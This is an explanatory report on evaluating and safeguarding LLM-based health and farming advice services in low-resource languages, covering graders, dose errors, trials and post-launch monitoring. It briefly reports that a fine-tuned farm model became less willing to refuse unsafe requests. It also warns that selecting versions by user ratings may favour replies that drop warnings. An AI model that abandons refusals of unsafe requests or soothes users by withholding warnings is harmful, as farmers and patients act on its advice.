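The way a test is built and graded can make a model look better or worse in a language than it is. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 30 health conversations in six languages. The model scored 0.68 out of 1 in Swahili, 0.54 in Yoruba and 0.44 in English. English came last, probably because an LLM graded the English answers, while pairs of medical experts graded the others. The gap between Swahili and Yoruba is more informative because experts graded both, although they were different experts.

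Machine-translated test questions distort scores in a different way, because a model may fail on a bad translation that no user would write. *HealMed* (2026) had bilingual medical experts review and revise every translated question, then measured the distortion by comparing each model's scores on the questions before and after revision.

LLM judges are also less reliable outside English. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six clinicians who graded answers to Rwandan health workers' questions. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of 11 criteria. Most judges' grades were further from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda than in English, with MedGemma becoming more lenient and GPT-5 harsher. The clinicians often disagreed with each other too, so one native-speaking rater is not enough.

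### A launch decision for each language

In its account of the pilot, GiveDirectly asked how good language support should be before a charity uses these tools at scale. There is no agreed standard, but an operator can set its own with the following steps.

1. **Find out how users write.** Native speakers read a few hundred real messages and count the languages, scripts and mixtures. If most Hindi speakers use Latin letters, then Hindi in Latin letters needs its own test.
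2. **Write at least 59 emergencies for each language.** If the service misses none of them, the result supports a recall of at least 95%. The same 59 situations can serve every language, provided native speakers phrase them as a worried user would. A same-day warning for an immediate emergency counts as a miss, as does a reply in the wrong language.
3. **Have two clinicians who speak the language read the replies.** They should read every emergency reply and a sample of ordinary ones. At the $9.17 per answer that the Rwandan study paid its raters, two readings of 59 replies would cost about $1,080 per language.
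4. **Agree beforehand on what counts as harm.** The two Hausa raters disagreed about harm in 22 of 128 answers, nearly always because one counted an unintelligible or evasive reply to an emergency as harmful and the other did not. The stricter rule is better, since the user gets no warning either way.
5. **Decide on each language separately.** A change of LLM or translation software means testing and deciding again.

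| Test result in the language | Decision |
|---|---|
| Emergencies and ordinary answers both pass | Launch the full service |
| Emergencies pass, but clinicians find unsafe or confusing answers | Launch with template replies and nurses, without answers written by the LLM |
| Emergencies fail | Do not launch; send a fixed message and offer a person to call |

The middle option suits many smaller languages because a native speaker can translate and check 30 template replies in a few days, while nobody can check every answer an LLM might write.

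People who write in an unsupported language should get a message in that language saying the service cannot answer them, written by a native speaker and recorded as a voice note. For example, the message could say, "We cannot answer questions in Hausa yet. If you are bleeding heavily, have fits or cannot feel your baby move, go to hospital now. To speak to a nurse in Hausa, call this number between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m." If the software cannot tell which language a message is in, it can send the warning in each of the main local languages. The operator should offer the phone number only if a Hausa speaker answers it.

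## Making advice to farmers safe

Farming services need the same tests of languages and whole conversations as health services, but bad farm advice does harm differently. A farmer who has sprayed the wrong chemical has no equivalent of a hospital that can save the crop. Some mistakes take weeks to show. Seedlings sown too early may come up and then dry out, and a farmer who uses too little pesticide may wait for it to work while the pest spreads. The farmer can lose a season's income. Neighbouring farmers also face the same pest in the same weeks, so the same wrong answer can damage many fields before anyone complains.

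In July 2026 Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in eastern China, used a drone to spray about 25 acres of sesame with a mixture that an AI chatbot had recommended. By the next day most of the crop had withered, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* (2026). The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) puts the loss at about 150,000 yuan, or more than $20,000. The mixture contained fomesafen, which kills broadleaf weeds, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant.

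TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reports that the chatbot carried a warning that its output might be wrong and needed checking. But Wu, the farmer, had used AI for about a year and had come to rely on it. The company told The Star that its AI had no knowledge base of its own and drew on public information from the internet. A list of the herbicides that suit each crop would have prevented this answer.

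TechRadar calls the herbicide "flusulfasulfaether", apparently a literal translation of its Chinese name. An advice service that translates its replies could make the same mistake, and the farmer would look for a product that no shop sells. Software should copy product names, doses and units into the reply unchanged. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026), a set of test questions for farm advice in Bangladesh, applies this rule across six Bengali dialects.

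### Questions that can ruin a crop or poison someone

| Question | What can go wrong | Safer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which pesticide to use | The product kills the crop or spares the pest | Name only products registered for that crop and pest |
| How much to use, and what to mix it with | An overdose, or a mixture that damages the crop | Copy the dose from the label; suggest no mixture that the label does not allow |
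| How to spray safely | The farmer, or whoever eats the crop, is poisoned | Put protective gear and the waiting time before harvest in the same message as the dose |
| How to use a banned product | Poisoning or a fine | State that it is banned and offer a legal alternative |
| What a photo shows | Treatment for the wrong disease | Give the likely causes and a way to tell them apart |
| When to plant | Seed lost when the rain stops | Give a condition, such as soaked soil, as well as a date |
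| Whether to buy an input | Debt for little gain | Give the cost and say what happens without it |

*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) also lists doses, misdiagnosis and spending on inputs among high-risk subjects. It advises against firm diagnoses from text alone and against unclear mixtures. The other replies in the table are judgements.

Dose errors can be large. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of imidacloprid, an insecticide that farmers should mix at 0.5 ml per litre of water. An answer of 5 ml per litre reads just as smoothly, but a farmer who followed it would put 75 ml in a 15-litre sprayer instead of 7.5 ml.

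Advice can also give the correct dose for the wrong problem. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that software that recognises a pest in a photo usually lacks information on which treatments are legal or suit the crop's stage of growth. If photo diagnosis is right nine times in ten and the dose is always right for the disease named, one farmer in ten still gets a dose for the wrong disease.

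AI advice on planting dates depends on several software steps. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes how software answers a spoken question from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya. It transcribes the question, translates it into English, fetches a weather forecast and looks up the planting calendar for beans. The farmer hears an answer within five to eight seconds. An error in the forecast would mislead every bean farmer in the county who asked that week.

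A farming service also needs one health rule. If someone vomits, sweats heavily or struggles to breathe after spraying, the service should send a template reply telling them to go to hospital and take the container's label with them.

### How Farmer.Chat controls its answers

Farmer.Chat, Digital Green's farming service, answers from an approved library. Singh and colleagues report that the library for Kenyan dairy farmers includes training manuals, a guide to climate-smart farming and a table of banned products. Users pick a crop from a menu before asking a question, which should keep a coffee question from drawing on passages about potatoes. The software breaks the question into smaller ones, then searches the library. A separate service, Plantix, diagnoses diseases.

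Staff read conversation logs after farmers have received their answers, and turn some of the questions into model questions with agreed answers. According to an article on eTrade for all, a site run by a UN-led partnership on online trade, the usual practice is stricter, and experts check answers before farmers see them. Checking afterwards allows instant replies, but it can only protect farmers who ask later.

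Singh, Ganesh and colleagues describe a review routine in which four reviewers, each with five to ten years' experience in farm advice, score answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and local fit, and write corrections. A second reviewer independently scores 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles any difference of more than one point. Another 10% of the queue consists of answers the team has already scored, which shows whether a reviewer has become stricter or more lenient. The team throws out any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or leaves out required safety instructions.

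The reviewers prioritize common questions, since about 20% of question types account for 70% of messages. This lets four people improve many replies, but rare pests get less attention, and an LLM is probably more likely to guess about those. The team partly makes up for this by also selecting unusual questions and low-confidence answers for review.

The reviewers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less often on timing or on organic versus chemical treatment. Software could therefore check doses against a table, leaving the experts more time for questions of judgement.

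### What the evaluations of Farmer.Chat measured

Digital Green has published most of the evidence on its own service, Farmer.Chat. The table separates Digital Green's measures from those in a survey by the research company 60 Decibels. The survey covered Farmer.Chat and four other AI farming services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

| Measure | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that received an answer | About 75% | Digital Green |
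| Retrieved text that was relevant to the question | 71% | Digital Green, with an LLM judge |
| Answers that kept closely to the retrieved text | Nearly 80% | Digital Green, with an LLM judge |
| Answers that were highly relevant to the question | 67% | Digital Green, with an LLM judge |
| Farmers' willingness to recommend the five services | 60 on a scale from -100 to 100 | 60 Decibels |
| Farmers who did not find the information easy to understand | 33% | 60 Decibels |

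About 10% of answers strayed far from the retrieved text. If that share held for all 169,000 Kenyan questions the service had answered, about 17,000 replies did so. In one example, a farmer asked about late blight in coffee, and every statement in the reply was about bacterial blight. As with MATRI's judge, a high score means only that the reply matched the library.

Two-thirds of the unanswered questions were about subjects the library did not cover well enough. Leaving them unanswered was safer than letting the LLM fill the gap. Digital Green also had gender experts grade the replies to 60 questions. The service handled 59 well, but its replies about gender-based violence were inadequate. Even a farming service therefore needs a template reply with a helpline number for such questions.

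Digital Green's 2026 study tested a different design, in which one LLM is fine-tuned (given extra training) on facts approved by experts and a second LLM turns those facts into a friendly reply. On 200 pesticide questions, this design contradicted the experts' facts in about three cases (1.4%), compared with about six (3.2%) for ordinary models. If the two were equally prone to error, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time, so the test does not show that the new design is safer.

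The extra training also made replies more complete. They covered 50% of the experts' facts, up from 26%, but the share of the model's statements that matched those facts fell from 64% to 53%. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues accept this tradeoff because leaving out a precaution is dangerous. Many of the unmatched statements may be correct, but an operator should trust them less in pesticide advice, where one could name an unsuitable second product.

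*AgroAskAI* (2025), which presents a competing system, reports that independent evaluation of Farmer.Chat was restricted because users had to upload their own content or join a registered team. The 60 Decibels survey was independent of Digital Green's staff, but it measured satisfaction, and a farmer could give the highest rating before any harm from bad advice appeared. Collis and colleagues report that half of those who had not applied the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. Recommending a product the farmer cannot get is also a safety problem if the shopkeeper offers something else.

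### How research bodies test farm advice

CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, and its food policy institute, IFPRI, have worked on methods for testing these services. IFPRI's *Generative AI for Agriculture (GAIA)* describes how they used Farmer.Chat in Kenya and India in 2023 and 2024 to study whether its answers could be improved with CGIAR's research and material from CABI, a non-profit that specialises in crop pests. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that IFPRI and Digital Green have since tested the app with users in both countries. Because Digital Green was a partner, this work does not replace an outside audit.

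*Beyond the model*, an article by Kpodo, Jagannath and colleagues on IFPRI's site, recommends testing the LLM's knowledge, the farmer's experience of the whole service, and the way the operator manages risks. Precision Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, already tests its products this way. In one of its apps, farmers tapped the words beside the buttons for price, temperature and language instead of the buttons, so nothing happened. A test of the LLM alone would have missed this problem, which can affect safety because a farmer who cannot switch languages may misread a correct dose.

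Testers also have to ask each question more than once. Durgude's *Can AI Teach Farmers?* compared crop calendars from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and another chatbot with standard practice in India and found that the answers fluctuated. Testers for GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, a comparison of chatbots on weed control, often got different answers when they repeated a question. An operator that tests a pesticide question only once may see the right dose, while the next farmer who asks may get the wrong one.

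In June 2026 IFPRI and an African network of farm advisory bodies began joint work on AI tools in Kenya, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda (IFPRI, 2026). Involving these bodies makes sense because their members would have to handle the cases that the software cannot.

### Text messages change what farmers do

Trials of SMS advice provide some of the best evidence that farmers act on short messages. Singh and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which SMS reminders raised sugarcane yields by 8% and income by $54 per farmer, at two cents a message. Collis and colleagues cite later research that found a modest effect at low cost. Farmers will presumably act on bad advice too. These results support the use of SMS, but they don't measure the quality of an LLM's answers because the programmes sent prepared texts.

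The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports much larger gains for Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp service that gives tailored fertiliser plans and covers more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries. It reports yields 1.6 times as high and profits up to 4.7 times as high. The profit figure is the best case, and farmers who follow a fertiliser plan may already have more money or better land, so these figures are weaker evidence than a trial with a comparison group.

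### One wrong dose on 1,400 fields

Suppose a service has 100,000 users, and 2,000 of them ask about the same maize pest over 20 days. If the service gives them all the same incorrect dose and 70% follow the advice, 1,400 fields will get the wrong dose. About two-thirds of surveyed Kenyan users had acted on Farmer.Chat's advice, which is close to the 70% assumed here, although many of them followed it only partly. If the recommended dose is ten times too high, a farmer who applies half of it still uses five times the correct amount.

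Word of mouth can spread a wrong dose to more farmers. Farmer.Chat's users include lead farmers, who each pass advice to 15 to 30 others. If 100 of the 2,000 farmers in the example each told 20 neighbours, another 2,000 people would have the wrong dose, and the number of affected fields would double to 2,800. The table does not count these neighbours.

| Check | Farmers who receive the wrong dose | Fields sprayed with it |
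|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| An extension officer (public farm adviser) reviews the answer after 50 farmers have received it, and takes a day | 150 | 105 |
| The same review, and a correction reaches half of those farmers before they spray | 150 | About 53 |
| Software compares the dose with an official table before sending | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes the table lists the product for that crop and the software reads the units correctly. Checking against the table cannot reveal a wrong diagnosis, so the officer's review is still necessary.

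The service has to record which advice each farmer received so that it can send corrections. WhatsApp allows ordinary replies only within 24 hours of a farmer's last message, and many corrections will come later than that, so the operator should have Meta approve a message such as "Do not use the pesticide dose we sent you" before the season starts.

Asking farmers to try a treatment on a few rows first is another simple safeguard. Farmer.Chat's users often came to trust its advice after testing it on a small part of their land. A trial would probably have limited Wu's loss to a few rows of sesame instead of 25 acres, because the damage appeared overnight. But a small trial does not protect the person spraying or reveal a bad planting date in time.

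### Storing an answer or writing it afresh

If a service sends one stored answer to many farmers, a single error can reach all of them, though the average number of fields treated wrongly is the same as with separate answers. Suppose 2,000 farmers ask the same pesticide question, 4% of the LLM's answers give a wrong chemical or dose, and 70% of farmers follow the advice. If the LLM writes a separate answer for each farmer, about 80 answers are wrong and about 56 fields are treated wrongly. If the service sends everyone the same stored answer, there is a 96% chance that no field is treated wrongly and a 4% chance that about 1,400 are.

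An expert has to check a stored answer only once, whereas checking 2,000 separate answers at three minutes each would take 100 hours. If the expert catches five errors in six, the average number of affected fields falls from 56 to about nine. Fresh answers do not reliably limit the damage either, because an LLM that reads the same faulty passage may repeat the same error in many of them.

Pezego, a pest advice service that Li and colleagues tested in Ghana, stores answers that officers have approved. It reuses one only if the crop, the pest and the growth stage all match. It then calculates a score:

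score = 0.6 × match of location + 0.4 × similarity of the damage described

The location match and the description similarity each range up to 1, and the service reuses an answer only if the combined score is at least 0.83. If the locations match perfectly, the descriptions need a similarity of only about 0.58. If the location match is below about 0.72, even an identical description cannot reach the threshold. This limits the reuse of one region's advice in another. But two farmers with the same crop and pest may still use sprayers with different tank sizes, so a stored dose has to state the tank size it applies to.

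### Checking products and doses

Li and colleagues compared several versions of the service on 1,240 simulated cases. An LLM judge decided whether each reply followed every rule, such as naming only registered ingredients and respecting the waiting time before harvest.

| Version | Replies that complied with every rule |
|---|---|
| LLM alone | 62% |
| With a search of documents | 71% |
| With lookups in a pesticide database | 83% |
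| With further AI checks and rewriting | 89% |
| Full service, including reuse of approved answers | 94% |

The database lookup produced the largest single gain. An ordinary search finds passages with similar wording, but it can miss that a product is legal for maize but not tomatoes, or legal only before flowering. A register with separate columns for crop, product, growth stage and maximum dose lets ordinary software check each of these.

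The full version still broke at least one rule in about 74 of the 1,240 cases. In a comparison with extension officers on 135 real drafts, the judge missed three of the 19 that the officers had corrected. Li and colleagues report that the judge was 91.9% accurate, but their counts give an accuracy of 96%, so the reported agreement figures need checking.

Those 135 drafts came from training sessions for the officers, and 16 of the 19 corrections concerned the choice or dose of a pesticide. Officers added the names of brands that local shops sell and amounts per knapsack sprayer, such as 30 to 40 ml. Nine corrections also strengthened the advice on protective clothing and other precautions. An operator could include these details in its templates.

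An approved library does not eliminate dose errors, even if the search always finds the right passage. Reza and colleagues gave six LLMs the exact official passage needed to answer each treatment question. The models still gave unsupported chemical information in 4% to 7% of cases. The best model matched the source's chemical, dose and unit in only 54% of cases, although the strict scoring counted omissions as failures. It is safer to have software fill in the dose from a table and let the LLM write only the explanation.

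Reza and colleagues also test whether a model asks for a missing detail, such as the crop, and whether it refuses unsafe requests. Their own model became less likely to refuse after fine-tuning, so an operator that trains a model on farming facts should repeat its refusal tests afterwards.

### Whether extension officers can cope

Most countries have one extension officer for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank. At that ratio, 50 to 100 officers would cover 100,000 users. If a tenth of the users asked a pesticide question each month, each officer would have 100 to 200 drafts to check, or about five to ten per working day. Reusing approved answers for 60% of questions, as Pezego did in its simulation, would cut that to two to four per day.

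That seems manageable on average, but pests are seasonal. Questions to Farmer.Chat about pests and diseases surged in March and April 2024, when Kenyan officers would have been busiest in the fields. One lead farmer told Singh and colleagues that officers were not always available and sometimes did not answer the phone. The operator therefore needs to agree with the officers' employer on paid time for this work and set a rule for drafts that nobody checks. If a draft about pesticides goes unchecked, the service can send advice that involves no chemicals, such as removing infested plants, and tell the farmer that an officer has not yet confirmed a treatment.

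### Poisonings and crop losses

None of the evaluations of Farmer.Chat, Pezego or the other AI services described here counted poisonings or crop losses caused by the advice. Li and colleagues instead asked farmers and officers how much damage they thought the service had prevented. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues call for field trials, and Collis and colleagues report that several services are preparing studies of yields and income.

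Average yields can hide serious losses. If 98,600 farmers gained 8%, as in the sugarcane trial, and the other 1,400 lost their whole crop to one wrong dose, the average yield would still rise by about 6.5%. Studies therefore need to report how many farmers lost most of their crop, as well as the average yield.

Poisonings are even easier to miss, because a farming service asks about the crop, and a clinic treating a farmer for pesticide poisoning has little reason to ask where the farmer got advice on the dose. A service that gives pesticide advice can send a message a day or two after the farmer planned to spray, asking whether anyone felt ill, and another a few weeks later about the crop. If 300 farmers reply and none reports a poisoning, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. In the example above, that would be up to 14 of the 1,400 farmers who sprayed.

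## Measuring in trials whether the service helps

Expert ratings and test conversations measure how good a service's replies are, but not whether users act on them or whether their health improves. To measure those outcomes, researchers can randomly assign people to be offered the service or not, then compare the two groups. Without random assignment, the comparison would be unfair because people who choose to use the service usually differ from those who don't.

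*Conversational mHealth Platform Designed to Support Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence*, by Richardson, Vorster and colleagues, describes a South African pilot of a WhatsApp chatbot that reminded tuberculosis patients at a small public clinic to take their daily pills and rewarded them with mobile data. Treatment succeeded for 90% of the 42 patients who enrolled and 75% of the 102 who received standard care. But patients needed a phone with WhatsApp, which only 34% of those screened had, and 62% of those who enrolled had at least finished secondary school, compared with 21% of the others. After adjustment for age, sex, education and employment, the estimated gain was 12.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 30.4. The researchers have since begun a randomised trial in ten clinics and expect to finish collecting data in 2027.

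### The PROMPTS trial

Vatsa and colleagues randomised clinics instead of individual women, because women normally join PROMPTS, the Kenyan SMS service, at a clinic. They recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in eight counties in late 2021. At half the facilities, staff invited the women to join PROMPTS. Interviewers phoned women in both groups late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after birth. By the second call, 85% of women at the PROMPTS facilities reported receiving pregnancy advice by text, compared with 9% at the others.

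The researchers combined the women's answers into six scores and measured the gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary among the women. A gain of 0.08 standard deviations would move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

| Score | Gain in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | Example: without PROMPTS → with PROMPTS |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) | Signs of labour a woman could name: 1.81 → 2.04 |
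| Preparing for birth | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | Preparations made: 1.33 → 1.49 |
| Routine care | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | Had the recommended check-ups after birth: 41% → 48% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) | Always put the baby to sleep on its back: 3% → 5% |
| Content of check-ups after birth | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | Had a physical examination: 54% → 61% |
| Seeking care for danger signs | 0.04 (-0.01 to 0.08) | Sought care for a danger sign after birth: 14% → 16% |

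The first five gains are statistically significant, but only those in knowledge and newborn care remain significant without adjusting for differences between the women and between the clinics.

The sixth score, for seeking care, matters most for safety. Its confidence interval includes both zero and a gain as large as the one in knowledge, so the trial does not rule out an effect of PROMPTS on seeking care. For danger signs in pregnancy, the measure was the share of all women who said they had sought care for at least one, so it did not distinguish women who had no danger sign from women who had ignored one.

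If the effect really was small, one reason may be that women's knowledge of danger signs improved for pregnancy but not for the period after birth or for newborns. Lack of money may be another. The women lived an average of 24 minutes from their clinic, but only 27% could easily find 2,000 shillings (less than $20) if someone in the household needed treatment.

All the results come from what women told interviewers, and the women knew whether they were getting the texts. A mother who was texted advice to put her baby to sleep on its back may say that she does even if she doesn't. *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, the research non-profit that helped run the trial, lists breastfeeding among the practices that improved. But the trial found no significant difference in exclusive breastfeeding, which was already at 93%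 without PROMPTS.

The trial tested the whole package of scheduled texts, appointment reminders and helpdesk, so its results can't isolate the helpdesk's contribution. At 74 cents per woman, the package looks like good value for the gains in routine care. The trial ended in August 2022, before PROMPTS used an LLM to write answers, so it provides no evidence about the safety of those answers. It also provides little evidence about women who read poorly, since 95% of participants read English or Swahili without difficulty.

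### Messages written by people and messages chosen by AI

A larger trial in India, *A mobile messaging service for families on postnatal knowledge and practices* (Johnston, Suri and colleagues, 2025), tested a service in which staff answered families' questions. It randomised 24 hospitals where the non-profit Noora Health already taught new mothers and their families in person. Fifteen of the hospitals also offered families 25 WhatsApp messages over the 50 days after they went home. Staff referred families to a health provider for questions about medicines or diagnosis.

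In the trial of 21,937 mothers, the messages improved seven of the 11 practices measured. For example, the share of mothers who held the baby skin to skin rose by 9.2 percentage points, and the share who avoided cutting back on food rose by 7.1 points. Only 44% of the mothers in the WhatsApp group remembered seeing the messages, so the effect on those who read them may have been larger. An LLM service should have to match these results, because prepared texts and a small support team are simpler to make safe.

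Personalising messages with AI may add little benefit. Chadwick, Jaswal and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mobile Health Intervention (mDiabetes) to Reduce Diabetes Risk Behaviors*, followed 1,048 adults without diabetes in rural Karnataka, India, for six months in 2022. One group received a fixed series of WhatsApp messages about diet and exercise. The other received two messages a week, chosen by software from an expert-written collection based on each person's answers to earlier questions. By the end, 55.4% of the AI group and 53.6% of the fixed-message group exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. After adjustment, the odds of doing so were the same in both groups, and so was average body mass index.

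The share who exercised that much rose by about 15 points in each group. Chadwick and colleagues conclude that both kinds of message work, but their study had no group without messages, so the rise could have come from the season, the home interviews or people telling interviewers what they wanted to hear.

Accounts of the design also conflict. Chadwick and colleagues state that they did not randomise participants, but a submitted version of the paper, by Jaswal, Surya and colleagues, described them as "randomized". Kinsey, Wolf and colleagues appear to describe the same study in *Building a Personalized Messaging System for Health Intervention in Underprivileged Regions*. They also say that they divided people at random, and they report that the AI group improved more. However, they counted only members of the AI group who had answered at least half of the questions, and did not filter the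 other group in the same way. People who keep answering health questions for six months are probably keener to change their habits. An operator reading a trial report should check that the researchers counted everyone in their originally assigned group, including people who never used the service.

### More messages can mean more risk

MATRI, the Indian maternal-health service, has a randomised pilot of LLM answers. From 27 February 2026, the WhatsApp platform randomly assigned new users to MATRI or to the older system, which matches each question to a stored answer. Jha and colleagues compared the two groups over each user's first 14 days, leaving out greetings, button taps and other messages without content.

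| First 14 days | MATRI | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 14,961 | 15,038 |
| Sent at least one message with content | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Messages per assigned user | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Messages per user who wrote | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Sent more than five messages | 6.4% | 3.6% |

MATRI users sent 1.57 times as many messages as the comparison group, mainly because those who wrote sent more messages each. They also sent 1.58 times as many messages about a specific symptom or condition. The researchers removed nobody for inactivity, so the comparison is fair and gives good evidence that women find the LLM version easier to talk to.

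Greater use of the service is not evidence that its answers are safer. A woman may write again because the first reply helped, or because she did not understand it. A good warning can reduce the number of messages, since a woman who leaves for hospital stops writing. Jha and colleagues themselves say that greater use does not establish better knowledge, behaviour or health.

More use also increases the number of answers that could do harm. If 1% of replies were harmful in both systems, MATRI's 17,011 messages would have led to about 170 harmful replies and the older system's 10,899 to about 109. MATRI's rate of harmful replies would have to be about 36% lower to produce the same number. An operator that reports rising use to a funder should also report the estimated number of harmful replies.

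### Better decisions without a measurable gain in health

In the randomised trial of AI support for Kenyan clinicians, those with the tool made better decisions, but treatment failed about as often for their patients as for patients of clinicians without it. The trial did not use a messaging app. Researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without being doctors, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

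After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), which is a reason to be cautious about both results. An expert review found no serious adverse event related to the tool.

Most primary care patients recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so even better decisions may change few outcomes. An operator with only expert ratings of its answers should expect an even smaller effect on health, because users also have to understand the advice and be able to follow it.

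### Why trials rarely detect rare harm

Suppose that one user in 1,000 suffers a serious event, such as a death or a stay in intensive care, without the service, and that bad advice raises this to 1.5 in 1,000. For a service with a million users, that would be 500 extra serious events. Researchers usually plan a trial with 5% significance, which means accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

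n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0015, the formula gives about 78,000 people per group. Even then, the researchers would expect only 78 events in one group and 117 in the other.

| Rate without the service | Rate with the service | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
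| 100 in 1,000 | 150 in 1,000 | 680 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 15 in 1,000 | 7,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 78,000 |

The PROMPTS trial had about 3,000 women per group, so at these rates we would expect three serious events in the group without the service and four or five in the group with it. In MATRI's pilot, which had about 15,000 people per group, Jha and colleagues could reliably have detected only a rise from 1 to about 2.3 serious events in 1,000, even if they had recorded such events and every assigned user had used the service.

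In practice the required sample is larger still. Women at the same clinic share its staff and its distance from a hospital, so each additional woman from one clinic adds less information than a woman from a new one. Vatsa and colleagues planned for a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of women at the same facility. With 150 women per facility, that multiplies the required sample by 1 + 149 × 0.01, or about 2.5, to about 195,000 women per group. The correlation may be lower for rare events, which would make the increase smaller.

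People who never use the service also dilute the measured effect. If only one in five of those assigned to it ever messages it, as in MATRI's pilot, and bad advice affects only them, the rate in the whole group rises from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000. A trial would need about 1.6 million people per group to detect that increase.

Follow-up surveys can also miss people who came to harm. Mothers who have died cannot respond, and interviewers in the PROMPTS trial allowed women who had lost a baby to decline the interview. In that trial, 619 eligible women did not complete the last survey, and a few deaths among them could hide a difference of one or two events. Johnston and colleagues lost 37% of mothers to follow-up, and those whose newborn had gone back into hospital were more likely to be lost. A trial designed to count serious harm therefore needs hospital records, or a relative's phone number collected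 at enrolment.

Hospital admissions are more common than deaths, but harder to interpret. In the Indian trial, 1.6% of mothers in the WhatsApp group reported an admission after going home, compared with 1.2% of mothers in the other group. For newborns, the rates were 5.9% and 6.8%. A higher rate might mean that more mothers fell ill, or that more of those who were ill went to hospital.

Benefits can also mask harm. If a service saves 20 women by sending them to hospital, but 20 others die because it reassured them, the trial's two groups will have the same number of deaths. Finding the second 20 requires reading the conversations and tracing what happened afterwards, which is a task for monitoring after launch.

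### A trial that an operator can afford

A more practical outcome is whether women with a danger sign reached care within a day. If half of them do so without the service, showing a rise to 60% would take about 385 women with a danger sign in each group, and showing a fall to 45% would take about 1,560. Interviewers should ask every woman in both groups about her symptoms, including those who never wrote to the service, because a better service may prompt more women to report symptoms in the chat.

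An operator that does not want to withhold its service can randomise users between two versions, as MATRI's partners did. This suits a service whose LLM changes often, because trial results can be out of date by the time they are published. The version of PROMPTS that Vatsa and colleagues tested was more than two years old when they published their results in 2025. Comparing versions can show whether an update has made the service worse, but not whether either version is better than no service.

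The operator should set the number of women in advance and interpret "no significant difference" cautiously, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. If each group had 400 women with a danger sign, a trial would detect a fall from 50% to 45% only about three times in ten.

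## Finding harm after launch

Most trials are too small to detect rare harm, so operators have to look for it after launch. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher at Virginia Tech, described to NPR a woman who reports something urgent to a system that treats it as routine, and asked, "Would someone catch that? How quickly?" If an LLM answered her and no nurse read the thread, nobody will catch the error unless the operator checks for it.

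### Why harm stays unseen

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that clinicians, relatives and regulators cannot see the private conversations in which advice goes wrong. The operator of an advice service can at least read its users' conversations with it.

But a thread rarely shows what happened after the advice. If a service tells a woman that her headache is normal and she has a seizure that night, she probably won't write again. Her thread then looks the same as one from a woman whose headache went away. In MATRI's pilot, more than one in five people who wrote to the LLM version sent only one message with content in their first 14 days, so silence is too common to serve as a warning.

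Clinics don't fill the gap in detecting harm from advice services, because the patient sees the AI's advice and the clinician doesn't. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) describes the opposite problem in American hospitals, where patients and families are often the first to notice harm but the AI tools that clinicians use are largely invisible to them. A nurse who admits a woman with seizures records the seizures, but not the message that advised her to rest. The person harmed may also not be the user. In Nigeria, about 11% of women's health conversations with ChatGPT concerned a dependent, and a child's clinic record doesn't link to the conversation on the mother's phone.

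Relying on user ratings can increase harm, because people may like being told not to worry. An operator that chooses between two versions of a system by their ratings may pick the one that withdraws its warnings.

### Searching the message log

Automatic alerts are the cheapest way to look for harm after launch. In Noora Health's triage system, the LLM step costs about 0.09 cents a message before translation, or about $47 a month for 50,000 messages, according to Jagga and colleagues. At that price, an operator can afford to check every message a second time. Useful alerts would flag a danger sign that got an ordinary answer, a warning that the service later softened, and a reply that never reached the user. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (2026), a study of logs from a Nigerian maternal-health chatbot, found that WhatsApp's 24-hour limit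 on ordinary replies explained most failed messages.

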